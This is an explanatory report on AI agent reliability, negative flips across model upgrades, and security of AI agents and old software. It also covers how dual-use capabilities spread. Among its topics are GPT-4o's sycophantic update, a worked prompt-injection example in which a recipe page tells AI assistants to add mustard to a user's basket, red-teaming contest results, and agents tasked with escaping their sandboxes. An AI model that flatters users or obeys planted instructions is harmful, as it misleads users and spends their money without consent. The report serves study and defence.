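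### How far these results reach

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of what people ask agents to do. They also used only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each set, and a different one might have changed the results. The safety scores depend on another model's judgement. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in practice, because some agents are most accurate at a higher temperature.

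Princeton's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, covers 15 agents, the same number as the paper. All the models in the paper came out before GPT-6 Astra, so the results can't show whether the autumn 2026 releases follow the same pattern.

The researchers argue that reliability needs to be studied separately from capability. An agent that is always right is perfectly consistent, but present agents are far from that on realistic tasks. I think the case for separate study is a little weaker for easy work, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task scores 0.96 for consistency and gets five attempts in a row right 95% of the time. At the accuracies in the study, though, two equally accurate agents can behave quite differently.

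The group also argues that its twelve measures could have given early warning of the failures involving Replit, OpenAI's Operator and the New York City chatbot. That is plausible, but the group matched each failure to a suitable measure after the event, and nobody had run the measures on those systems beforehand.

Consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks five times for birthday party ideas would like five different lists. Moderate reliability may be enough when a person reviews each result, and the researchers credit human review for the wide use of AI programming assistants despite their faults. An agent that issues refunds without supervision needs to be more reliable.

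### What an average hides in an upgrade

A customer considering an upgrade may worry that the new model, even if it is better on average, will fail at tasks the old one got right. Suppose the old model gets 80 of a firm's 100 test tasks right and the new model gets 88. The new model may have solved 12 of the 20 tasks the old model got wrong, but failed 4 of the 80 that the old model got right.

Each of those 4 tasks is a *negative flip*, a task that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The *negative flip rate* is the number of negative flips divided by the number of tasks the old version got right, which here is 4/80, or 5%. The averages alone are consistent with any rate from 0 to 15%, because the new version fails 12 tasks and the old version could have gotten anywhere from none to all of them right.

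An upgrade that fixes 12 tasks and breaks 4 can do more harm than good at first. By the time of the upgrade, the firm knows which 20 tasks the old model fails and has people doing them by hand, while it trusts the model with the other 80. On the first day after the switch, the 12 fixes save no work because people are still doing those tasks, and errors on the 4 broken tasks reach customers unchecked. The balance improves once the firm has identified both groups, which it can do only by testing each task.

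Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips in real updates to open-weight models. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. Some of their results, for four updates and four tests, are below.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost |
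|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (simple mathematics) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MBPP (programming) | +2.2 | 26 of 257 (10.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

An upgrade's gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how many correct answers it loses. Qwen3 beat Qwen2.5 by similar margins on multiple choice and simple mathematics, but its flip rate was eleven times as high on multiple choice. Its 2.1-point gain there is the net result of about 430 newly correct answers and 365 that Qwen2.5 had right but Qwen3 got wrong.

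A lucky guess that the new model fails to repeat counts as a negative flip, so some of those losses probably involved little real ability. The models answered the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and flips were concentrated in questions where the old model had been least confident. In mathematics and programming, the old model's confidence predicted flips less well, so lucky guesses are a less convincing explanation there.

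Inconsistency can also produce flips when the agent hasn't changed. If Agent A from the earlier example takes the same test twice, it will fail 10% of the tasks it solved the first time. Anyone who compared two versions by running each once would blame the upgrade for such failures. Sheng and Lu reduced this problem by always taking the model's most probable next word. A firm using an agent in ordinary conditions should run both versions several times on each task, and compare the difference between versions with the difference between two runs of the old one.

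### Predicting flips and falling back

If a firm could tell which requests were likely to flip, it could send those to the old model and the rest to the new one. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs, including the new model's low confidence in its answer and comparisons of the two versions, such as the probability each assigned to the other's answer. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that had stayed correct. Random ranking would score 0.5.

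The new model's confidence scored well on MMLU-Pro, at 0.82 to 0.85, but this counted only questions that the old model had answered correctly. A firm handling a live request does not know whether the old model would have been right. When all the questions were included, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence then also picks out questions that both models get wrong, and returning to the old model does not help with those.

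Comparing versions more often added useful information on programming and harder mathematics, but no warning sign worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The researchers then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model in three cases. The comparison signals caught 27% to 31% of the flips. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points in one case, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. The gain in the third case was three correct answers out of 164, because the old model fixed five flips but got two problems wrong that the new model had got right.

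This is weak evidence for falling back automatically. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the warning signs after seeing the results, whereas a firm would have to choose them beforehand. Running both models also costs more than running one. All the models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The method needs each model's internal probabilities, which companies selling access to closed models do not expose, so most customers of frontier models could not use it as it stands.

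### One upgrade, two sets of instructions

Large commercial models show the same pattern of gains and losses. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studies models that grade search results from 0 to 3 by how well a passage answers a query. People had already graded the same passages. The researchers kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model, testing successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama.

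Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did. With the shorter of two sets of instructions, its exact agreement rose from 46.8% to 54.1% on one collection of queries and from 58.8% to 62.0% on the other. But it got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older version had got right.

They describe such figures as shares of the old model's correct judgements, but the arithmetic works only if they are shares of all judgements. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, for example, average agreement fell so far that the new model must have got wrong over a third of the grades the old one got right, but they report 28.0%. On the definition used above, the negative flip rate for the Flash Lite upgrade would be about 11%, which strengthens their case.

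Whether the GPT Mini upgrade helped also depended heavily on the instructions. With the short set, exact agreement on the first collection fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a longer set, in which the model rated how well each passage answered a list of prepared questions, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. Two teams that read the same launch announcement could therefore have seen opposite results.

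Smaller upgrades tended to break less. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, released within a few months of each other, only 2.3% of all judgements went from right to wrong with the short instructions. To test whether random variation explained the changes, Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times on the first collection. Average agreement hardly moved between runs, but individual judgements could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

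The researchers also looked for the causes of lost judgements in the Gemini Flash family. With the short instructions, 31% were lost because the model focused on one word or detail at the expense of the whole passage. With the long instructions, 18% were lost because the model reasoned soundly but then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models under study, classified these errors, so the classifier came from the same family as the models it assessed. The researchers checked 50 cases by hand and agreed with its classifications.

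### Two failures that users noticed first

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which made the model *sycophantic*, or far too flattering and agreeable. It praised poor ideas and reinforced users' anger and doubts. The rollout finished on 25 April. By the 28th OpenAI had begun restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about a day.

OpenAI published an explanation on 2 May. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believed that this and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. People often like an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree too much.

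The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. That trial had much the same weakness as the new reward, since it also measured what pleased people in the moment. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns.

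Anthropic's trouble later that year came from the systems that run Claude, not from a new model. Its post-mortem of 17 September 2025 describes three separate faults. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

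The other two faults began on 25 August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A change to the code that selects each next word exposed a bug in a *compiler*, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, and made some answers worse. During September, Anthropic fixed the three faults or reversed the changes that caused them.

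User complaints alerted Anthropic to the decline, which its own tests had missed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and three overlapping faults on different servers produced complaints that no single cause could explain. OpenAI's fault changed the standard model's tone for everyone and lasted days, while Anthropic's routing error at first affected fewer than 1% of requests and lasted weeks. That is roughly what one would expect if companies rely on users to detect faults, since fewer users encounter a rare one.

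### Fixed versions and their retirement

Companies that build products on a model usually access it through a programming interface, where many model developers let them choose a *fixed version*. The name of a fixed version often includes a date, and the developer does not change its parameters. Customers can often use a general name instead, which the developer may reassign to a newer version. People using a chat application rarely have this choice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and restored it for paying subscribers only after they complained.

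A fixed version keeps earlier test results relevant. If a firm has tested a model on 300 of its own tasks, the results still apply to the model it uses next month, and the firm will not receive an update like GPT-4o's without agreeing to it. However, only the parameters are fixed. The developer can still change its servers, safeguards and tools, and Anthropic's faults affected customers who had simply kept using the same Claude model. The customer's environment also changes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that databases move and outside services alter their formats, and they recommend repeating reliability tests at intervals even when the agent stays the same.

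The protection also lasts only until the developer retires the old model. Developers eventually do this because running an old model takes computers they could use for a new one. Requests to the retired version then fail, including any risky requests a customer had planned to send back to it. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. Customers who run open-weight models on their own machines have no such deadline, because nobody can withdraw a copy they have already downloaded.

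Waiting for the deadline is also risky. A firm that stays on one version for two years may have to move up several generations at once, and Yu and colleagues found some of their largest losses when the generation changed. Regular small upgrades might break less at a time, though each needs its own testing. Going back after a good upgrade is not easy either. In the same study, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of judgements from right to wrong, and moving back turned 21.8% from right to wrong, because the older model was much worse overall.

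Sixty days is enough for a useful check if the firm has kept its old tasks and the correct results. It can run the replacement on 300 varied tasks that the old version handled correctly. If none fails, the rule of three puts the negative flip rate below 1% for work like that sample. Without such a check, the firm can reasonably expect a newer model to do better on average, and perhaps to break fewer rules, but it has no evidence about the tasks it stopped supervising because the old model always got them right.

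## Security of new AI systems and of old software

A firm that keeps an old model to avoid negative flips may also hope to be safer from attackers. New AI products have weaknesses that ordinary programs lack, and researchers have broken into several of them within months of launch. But some flaws in old programs have survived years of repairs, and AI systems are now finding them.

### Why agents open new ways in

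An ordinary shopping site accepts text from strangers, but a programmer has decided in advance what the site will do with it. An AI agent decides what to do after reading the text. To be useful, it usually also holds *credentials*, the passwords or digital tokens that let it log in to its user's accounts and act in them. Someone who influences what the agent reads may therefore be able to use those accounts without permission.

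*Prompt injection* is an attack that puts instructions into the text a model processes, to make it do something its user or operator didn't want. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves them in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else.

Suppose a woman asks her agent to find a recipe for lentil soup and put the ingredients in her online grocery basket. The agent opens a recipe page whose owner has added a line telling AI assistants that the soup needs two jars of the owner's mustard. The agent's software adds the page to the same sequence of text as the woman's request. The model chooses its next action based on all of that text, so it may treat the mustard as part of her request. If so, it puts two jars in the basket, and to the shop this looks like a logged-in customer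 buying mustard.

An attacker can put instructions in a web page that a language model reads, without guessing a password or exploiting a programming error. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that text entered as a customer's name can't run as a command. A language model receives both as one stream of text. Developers can label the web page as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but training only makes the model likely to ignore them.

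ZDNet Korea's *오픈AI, '챗GPT 아틀라스' 보안 한계 인정…"프롬프트 인젝션 취약* (2025) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advises organisations to limit the damage instead. OpenAI took much the same view of ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. Researchers demonstrated attacks on Atlas soon after its release in October 2025. In one, a few sentences in a Google Docs file changed what the browser did. OpenAI then trained an AI attacker that found weaknesses human testers had missed, but it did not publish how much its fixes reduced the attacks' success rate.

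Another OpenAI agent, Deep Research, could read its user's email. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable* reports that researchers at the security firm Radware found a flaw in the agent that could let attackers steal data from Gmail accounts without the owner clicking on anything. OpenAI introduced the agent in February 2025 and patched the flaw by 3 September. Radware saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

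Agents also have ordinary programming errors, which are more serious because agents hold credentials. OpenAI's Codex, for example, uses tokens to access GitHub, where many programmers store their code. The tokens are short-lived but have broad permissions by default, according to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*. The security firm BeyondTrust found that Codex did not check the names of *branches* (parallel versions of a project) before using them, so a maliciously named branch could run commands and steal a token. BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026). OpenAI issued a first patch within a week and further protections by late January.

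Other researchers reported a separate Codex flaw on 2 June 2026, and Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) made it public on 10 September. The attack works only if the victim opens a malicious folder, but programmers routinely open other people's folders in their work.

### A public contest to break agents

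The best evidence on how well agents resist such attacks comes from a contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make agents break their rules. The organisers built 44 scenarios with simulated tools and ran them on 22 frontier models, whose names they hid from the competitors. In one scenario, a medical clerk's assistant had to keep each patient's records from other patients. In another, an agent selling insulin had to respect a legal price limit. An AI system judged each attack first, and experts from the British and American AI safety institutes handled appeals.

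Competitors made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The main measure, the share of sessions with at least one success, was 12.7%. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, so an agent that is fairly good at refusing its own user may be much worse at ignoring instructions planted in a document. Every model broke its rules repeatedly, and competitors achieved every kind of violation the organisers had asked for.

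The researchers then collected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attack per scenario was enough to make the models misbehave in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all of them. The failure rates of models from the contest were high partly because the researchers had picked attacks that worked, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, failed too.

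More capable models were only slightly more resistant to attacks on average, with too many exceptions for a buyer to treat capability as a sign of security. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on standard tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. The models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different resistance. Extra time to reason made Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little more resistant and hardly helped o3-mini. Attacks that beat the most resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses.

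These rates come from paid, persistent attackers who got immediate feedback, so they are closer to what a criminal with time to spare could achieve. They do not predict how often an ordinary customer's agent will go wrong.

Several layers of defence seem to help. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 217 active players. About 98% solved the introductory task, which had simple protection, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had defences in several steps. A third of the players is still a large share if the defences protect something valuable, such as a payroll.

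Newer models have improved, though unevenly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a second large competition, in which 8,648 of 272,000 attempts against 13 models succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate of 3.2% is close to the first contest's 3.4%, but the two are not directly comparable because attackers in the second contest also had to hide what they had done from the user. Capability again predicted resistance poorly. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker making independent attempts would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts.

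The environment an agent works in also affects how well it resists injections. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports no successful injections in a programming environment, even when the attacker had 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 20 attempts would be enough to succeed 98% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. A firm could therefore give agents only the kinds of work in which they resist attack.

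### A protocol that added authorisation later

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. For example, a company that wants agents to use its calendar can build one MCP server instead of a separate connection for every AI product. Anthropic published the protocol on 25 November 2024, and other large developers adopted it within months.

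The first version of the specification had no standard way for a remote server to check what a client was allowed to do. The revision of 26 March 2025, four months after release, added an optional one. The revision of 18 June required clients to state which server a token was meant for, so that a malicious server could not obtain a token that worked on other servers.

A specification does not change servers that people have already set up. In July 2025, researchers at the security firm Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the open internet and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools to a visitor who had not logged in. This does not prove that a stranger could have used every tool, but a company would not normally make such a list public.

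The tools around the protocol had flaws as well. MCP Inspector, Anthropic's program for testing servers, accepted commands without checking who had sent them (CVE-2025-49596, in the standard numbering of publicly known security flaws). An error in the login code of mcp-remote, a popular program for connecting to remote servers, let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer (CVE-2025-6514). Adding authorisation late had thus required new code, which brought new mistakes, though leaving it out would have been worse.

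MCP's early users did benefit from taking the risk. In December 2024, a developer connecting an agent to files on their own laptop had little need for remote authorisation, and experience with real servers probably improved the later design. Problems arose when people put servers on the internet before the design covered that use.

### OpenClaw's first weeks

OpenClaw spread even faster. This free agent runs on its owner's computer, takes orders through messaging applications and can read email, handle files and run commands. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it in November 2025 as a weekend project. At the end of January 2026, after two changes of name, he announced that it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. Stars are bookmarks and do not count users, but Censys, a company that maps the internet, saw the number of publicly reachable copies grow from about 1,000 to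 more than 21,000 in under a week. A reachable copy would normally still ask for a token before giving access.

The advisory for CVE-2026-25253 describes how an attacker could get that token. OpenClaw would connect to an address contained in a web link and send its token there without the owner's confirmation. An owner who clicked on a malicious link could lose control of the agent and everything it had access to. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw at the end of January, while the number of users was climbing.

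OpenClaw's owners could also download *skills*, small packages that teach the agent new tasks. In early February, researchers at Koi Security checked 2,857 skills in the main public collection and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Within days, the project arranged automatic scanning of new skills.

The project fixed its faults quickly, but Steinberger could not make thousands of people install an update. For anyone who had already run a malicious skill, changing passwords was more urgent than updating. A company with an ordinary sales process might have taken a year to reach as many computers, which would have given researchers time to report the flaws while few people were exposed.

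### Whether software becomes safer with age

Older software may not be safer than new products. Repairs remove flaws, and those that remain should be harder to find, so the rate of discovery should fall over time. Rescorla looked for this decline in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, but the data could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the versions that introduced them, and found that 87 were already present in the first version studied. About 55 of the 87 were reported in the first three and a half years and 29 in the last three and a half, and their statistical tests confirmed the decline.

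The improvement was slow. Half of those original flaws lasted at least 2.6 years after the study began, and the true figure is higher if others remained undiscovered. The original code still accounted for 62% of the flaws, because most of the system was old. At least 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since the first. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how much effort people put into looking for flaws, so the drop in reports might partly reflect less searching.

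In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with time. The gain seems to have come from removing old flaws, since today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

Google's Android team reported in September 2024 that *memory-safety* flaws, errors that let a program read or write memory it should not touch, become rarer as code ages. The team estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer of these flaws per line than new code. If their density falls by a constant proportion each year, these estimates imply that it halves every 1.7 to 2.8 years. Google had started writing new code in languages that prevent such errors, and memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to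 24% in 2024, even though a lot of old code remained. Google did not have to rewrite all of it, because repairs over time had already removed much of the danger.

### The honeymoon after a release

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs. For 431 of the releases (62%), the wait from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw was longer than the wait from the first flaw to the second. If people found flaws at a steady rate, the first wait would be longer about half the time. If they found the easiest flaws first, it would be longer less than half the time.

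The researchers call this early quiet period the *honeymoon*. Its median length was 110 days, with a range from a single day to more than three years. They attribute the honeymoon to attackers' unfamiliarity with a new program. Releases that reused more old code had shorter honeymoons because attackers already knew some of that code. The study relies on the dates of public reports, so a flaw that a criminal found early and kept secret would not have ended the honeymoon.

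These results are consistent if we distinguish the number of flaws in a program from people's skill at finding them. If *N* flaws remain and somebody finds each one with probability *s* in a given month, the expected number of discoveries that month is *N* × *s*. A new program has a high *N* and a low *s*. As attackers get to know it, *s* rises faster than repairs reduce *N*, so discoveries increase. Once *s* levels off, repairs gradually reduce discoveries. The table shows these stages for an imaginary program.

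| Stage | Flaws left | Monthly chance of finding each | Expected discoveries a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| One year later | 90 | 2% | 1.8 |
| Six years after that | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| A much better search tool arrives | 20 | 20% | 4 |

Clark and colleagues measured the rise from the first row to the second, and the OpenBSD and Android studies measured the fall from the second to the third. If a buyer sees no reported flaws in a three-month-old product, the product may belong in the first row.

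New AI products may have less time after release than other software before someone finds a way to attack them. Zou and colleagues found that attacks often carry over from one model to another, so an attacker can already know methods that work on a new product. Researchers demonstrated attacks on Atlas soon after its release, which fits this explanation, although they were also competing to publish.

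### Old flaws and new searchers

The last row of the table describes AI's effect on old software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations, had found serious flaws in widely used programs. The oldest was a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The error was present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but they could count only reported flaws.

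Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a program with 27 clean years a 27/28 chance, or 96%, of another clean year. The calculation assumes that next year will be like the previous ones. A long clean record is evidence about past attackers and their tools, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who can run a thousand copies of a capable model. Anthropic put the cost of about a thousand runs over OpenBSD at under $20,000, and those runs also produced dozens of other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

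Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many applications use to handle video. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. By the rule of three, that many runs without a detected failure suggest a failure rate below one in 1.6 million, but only for the kind of input the tools produced.

Old software could become more secure. If defenders searched the imaginary program at the new rate for a year and their repairs reached users, only one or two of the 20 flaws would remain.

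### A repair that nobody shipped

A fix for a security flaw in Brotli existed for eight months before it reached most users. Brotli is a free Google library that compresses data so that web pages load faster. Its decoder, which unpacks the data, had a memory-safety flaw in every version from 1.0.3 (2018) to 1.2.0. When the decoder received certain invalid data, it kept waiting for more input instead of reporting an error, and then wrote past the end of an eight-byte space in memory. An attacker could use this to crash a program or, with more effort, take it over.

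A Google engineer corrected the decoder's source code on 27 February 2026. According to iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js* (2026), he described the change as "detect and report invalid stream earlier" and did not mention security. Google did not issue a new version. Most users of a library install its numbered versions and do not follow each source edit, so they kept using the flawed decoder.

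OpenAI found the flaw in the autumn, when it set AI agents to break out of their restricted environments during a pause in training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI attributes the long delay to Brotli's maintainers not realising that the change fixed a security flaw, IBTimes UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps* (2026) reports. Google released corrected versions on 21 October, 236 days after the repair.

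Anyone could read the fix during those 236 days. OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026) points out that a person comparing the old and new source code would have known about the flaw long before the public did. AI makes such comparisons easier, since a model can check every change to a popular library for unannounced security fixes. Nobody has reported attacks from before the disclosure, so the delay may have done no harm, but Brotli's users were depending on attackers not noticing the fix.

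The slow release of a fix was itself the security failure here. A firm that installed every new version of Brotli was as exposed as one that had ignored updates since 2018, because the newest version still had the flaw. Holding back a new feature for more testing can protect users, but delaying a finished fix that attackers can already read protects them only from whatever the fix might break.

Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026) reports that by 26 October, only five days after the disclosure, the security firm ELLIO had recorded attempts to use the flaw on the internet. The address they came from had earlier probed other companies' products, which suggested to ELLIO that the attacker was looking for any vulnerable machine. Wiz, another security firm, found affected software in 91% of the cloud environments it examined, although a program is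 in danger only if it unpacks Brotli data that an attacker can supply.

One new version of Brotli could not protect every program that uses it, because many contain their own copy. Chrome and Firefox updated theirs, but desktop applications such as Slack and Signal include separate copies of the browser engine and need their own updates. Three older lines of Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, will never get a fix because their support has ended. Bazel, a tool for assembling programs from their parts, added the corrected Brotli to its registry on 26 October but kept the five older packages. A project set to use one of those will keep including the flaw in its software until someone changes the version number.

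## How dual-use capabilities spread, and what restricted release achieves

A model that can find a 27-year-old flaw is useful to attackers as well as defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic allowed only organisations it had chosen to use Claude Mythos Preview. The value of such a restriction depends on how soon others get an equally capable model and what defenders do before then.

### Falling costs

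In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain the spread of AI capabilities through the cost of *compute*, the processing power used to train a model. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars. The price of chips determines how many calculations *b* that money buys, and the quality of the training method determines how well the resulting model performs:

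*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) and *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so both functions rise over time. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). A given budget also buys better performance each year, including for the richest developers (the *performance effect*).

The cost of training an AI system to a given accuracy has fallen quickly. The number of calculations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the calculations needed for a standard image-recognition result every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost about 160-fold in four years. The actual fall was similar, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 for training a system to sort a well-known set of photographs with 93% accuracy.

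A hypothetical example shows both effects. Three developers have training budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million. A dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reach today, and costs fall tenfold every two years. The first developer can afford the capability now, the second in two years and the third in four. But in two years the first developer can spend the same $1 billion on a model that would cost $10 billion today, and that model may have a more dangerous capability that the other two lack.

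Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the largest developers and then to spread. For a while, a government can address the worst risks by overseeing a few companies, and those companies can use their lead to build defences. The lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. For instance, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them improves almost nothing. The lead grows when the largest developers raise their spending faster than everyone else, as they have often done, or keep their methods secret.

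According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If costs fall tenfold every two years, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's budget should be almost two and a half years behind. Yet 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models only six and a half months behind the best American ones. National totals are a crude guide to the budget of any one training run, but a difference this large suggests that compute only partly explains how capabilities spread.

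### Copying, theft and open weights

A competitor can save much of the cost of training a model by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July 2026 Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies and was asking for tighter export controls at the time, so its account needs independent support.

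Someone can also steal or leak a model's parameters. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, mention that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. Other developers publish their parameters as open weights. The original developer's options depend on the route.

| How the capability spreads | What the developer can still do | What it cannot undo |
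|---|---|---|
| Access through the developer's own servers | Close accounts, add safeguards, withdraw the model | What users have already learned or built |
| Distillation | Block the copier's accounts | The finished copy |
| Theft or leak | Prevent the next one | Copies of the files |
| Open weights | Publish a better version | Every download |
| Cheaper training | Keep its newest methods secret | Methods that others already know |

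Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* why open-weight models are harder to safeguard. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and ban the people responsible, but it can do neither when other people run the model on their own machines. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone with the parameters can often train the model to stop refusing. AISI's testers did not need to do that with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, because it refused only occasionally and complied after a few more attempts.

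An organisation may be able to download a model but lack the hardware to run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A small hospital is unlikely to have those. But other open-weight models are cheap to use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

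### Measuring the capability lag

The *capability lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its arrival in cheaper or open-weight models. Published figures range from about three months to a year, mostly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of general capability. On this index, the best open-weight model lagged the best available model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI measured the lag back to the most recent date whose best model the open-weight model had caught up with. The standard for catching up was lenient, since the open-weight model had to score higher in only 5% of recalculations using resampled test results. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

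The choice of standard matters a lot for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model. On its release in April 2026 it scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 from the previous August but below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 from November, which Google had released. By the strict standard, it was therefore at least five months behind at release. But the uncertainty range for its score ran from 148 to 159, so by the lenient standard it could count as level with more recent models.

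AISI looked only at cyber capabilities. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks. The one it describes in most detail requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on that network as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, though it considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

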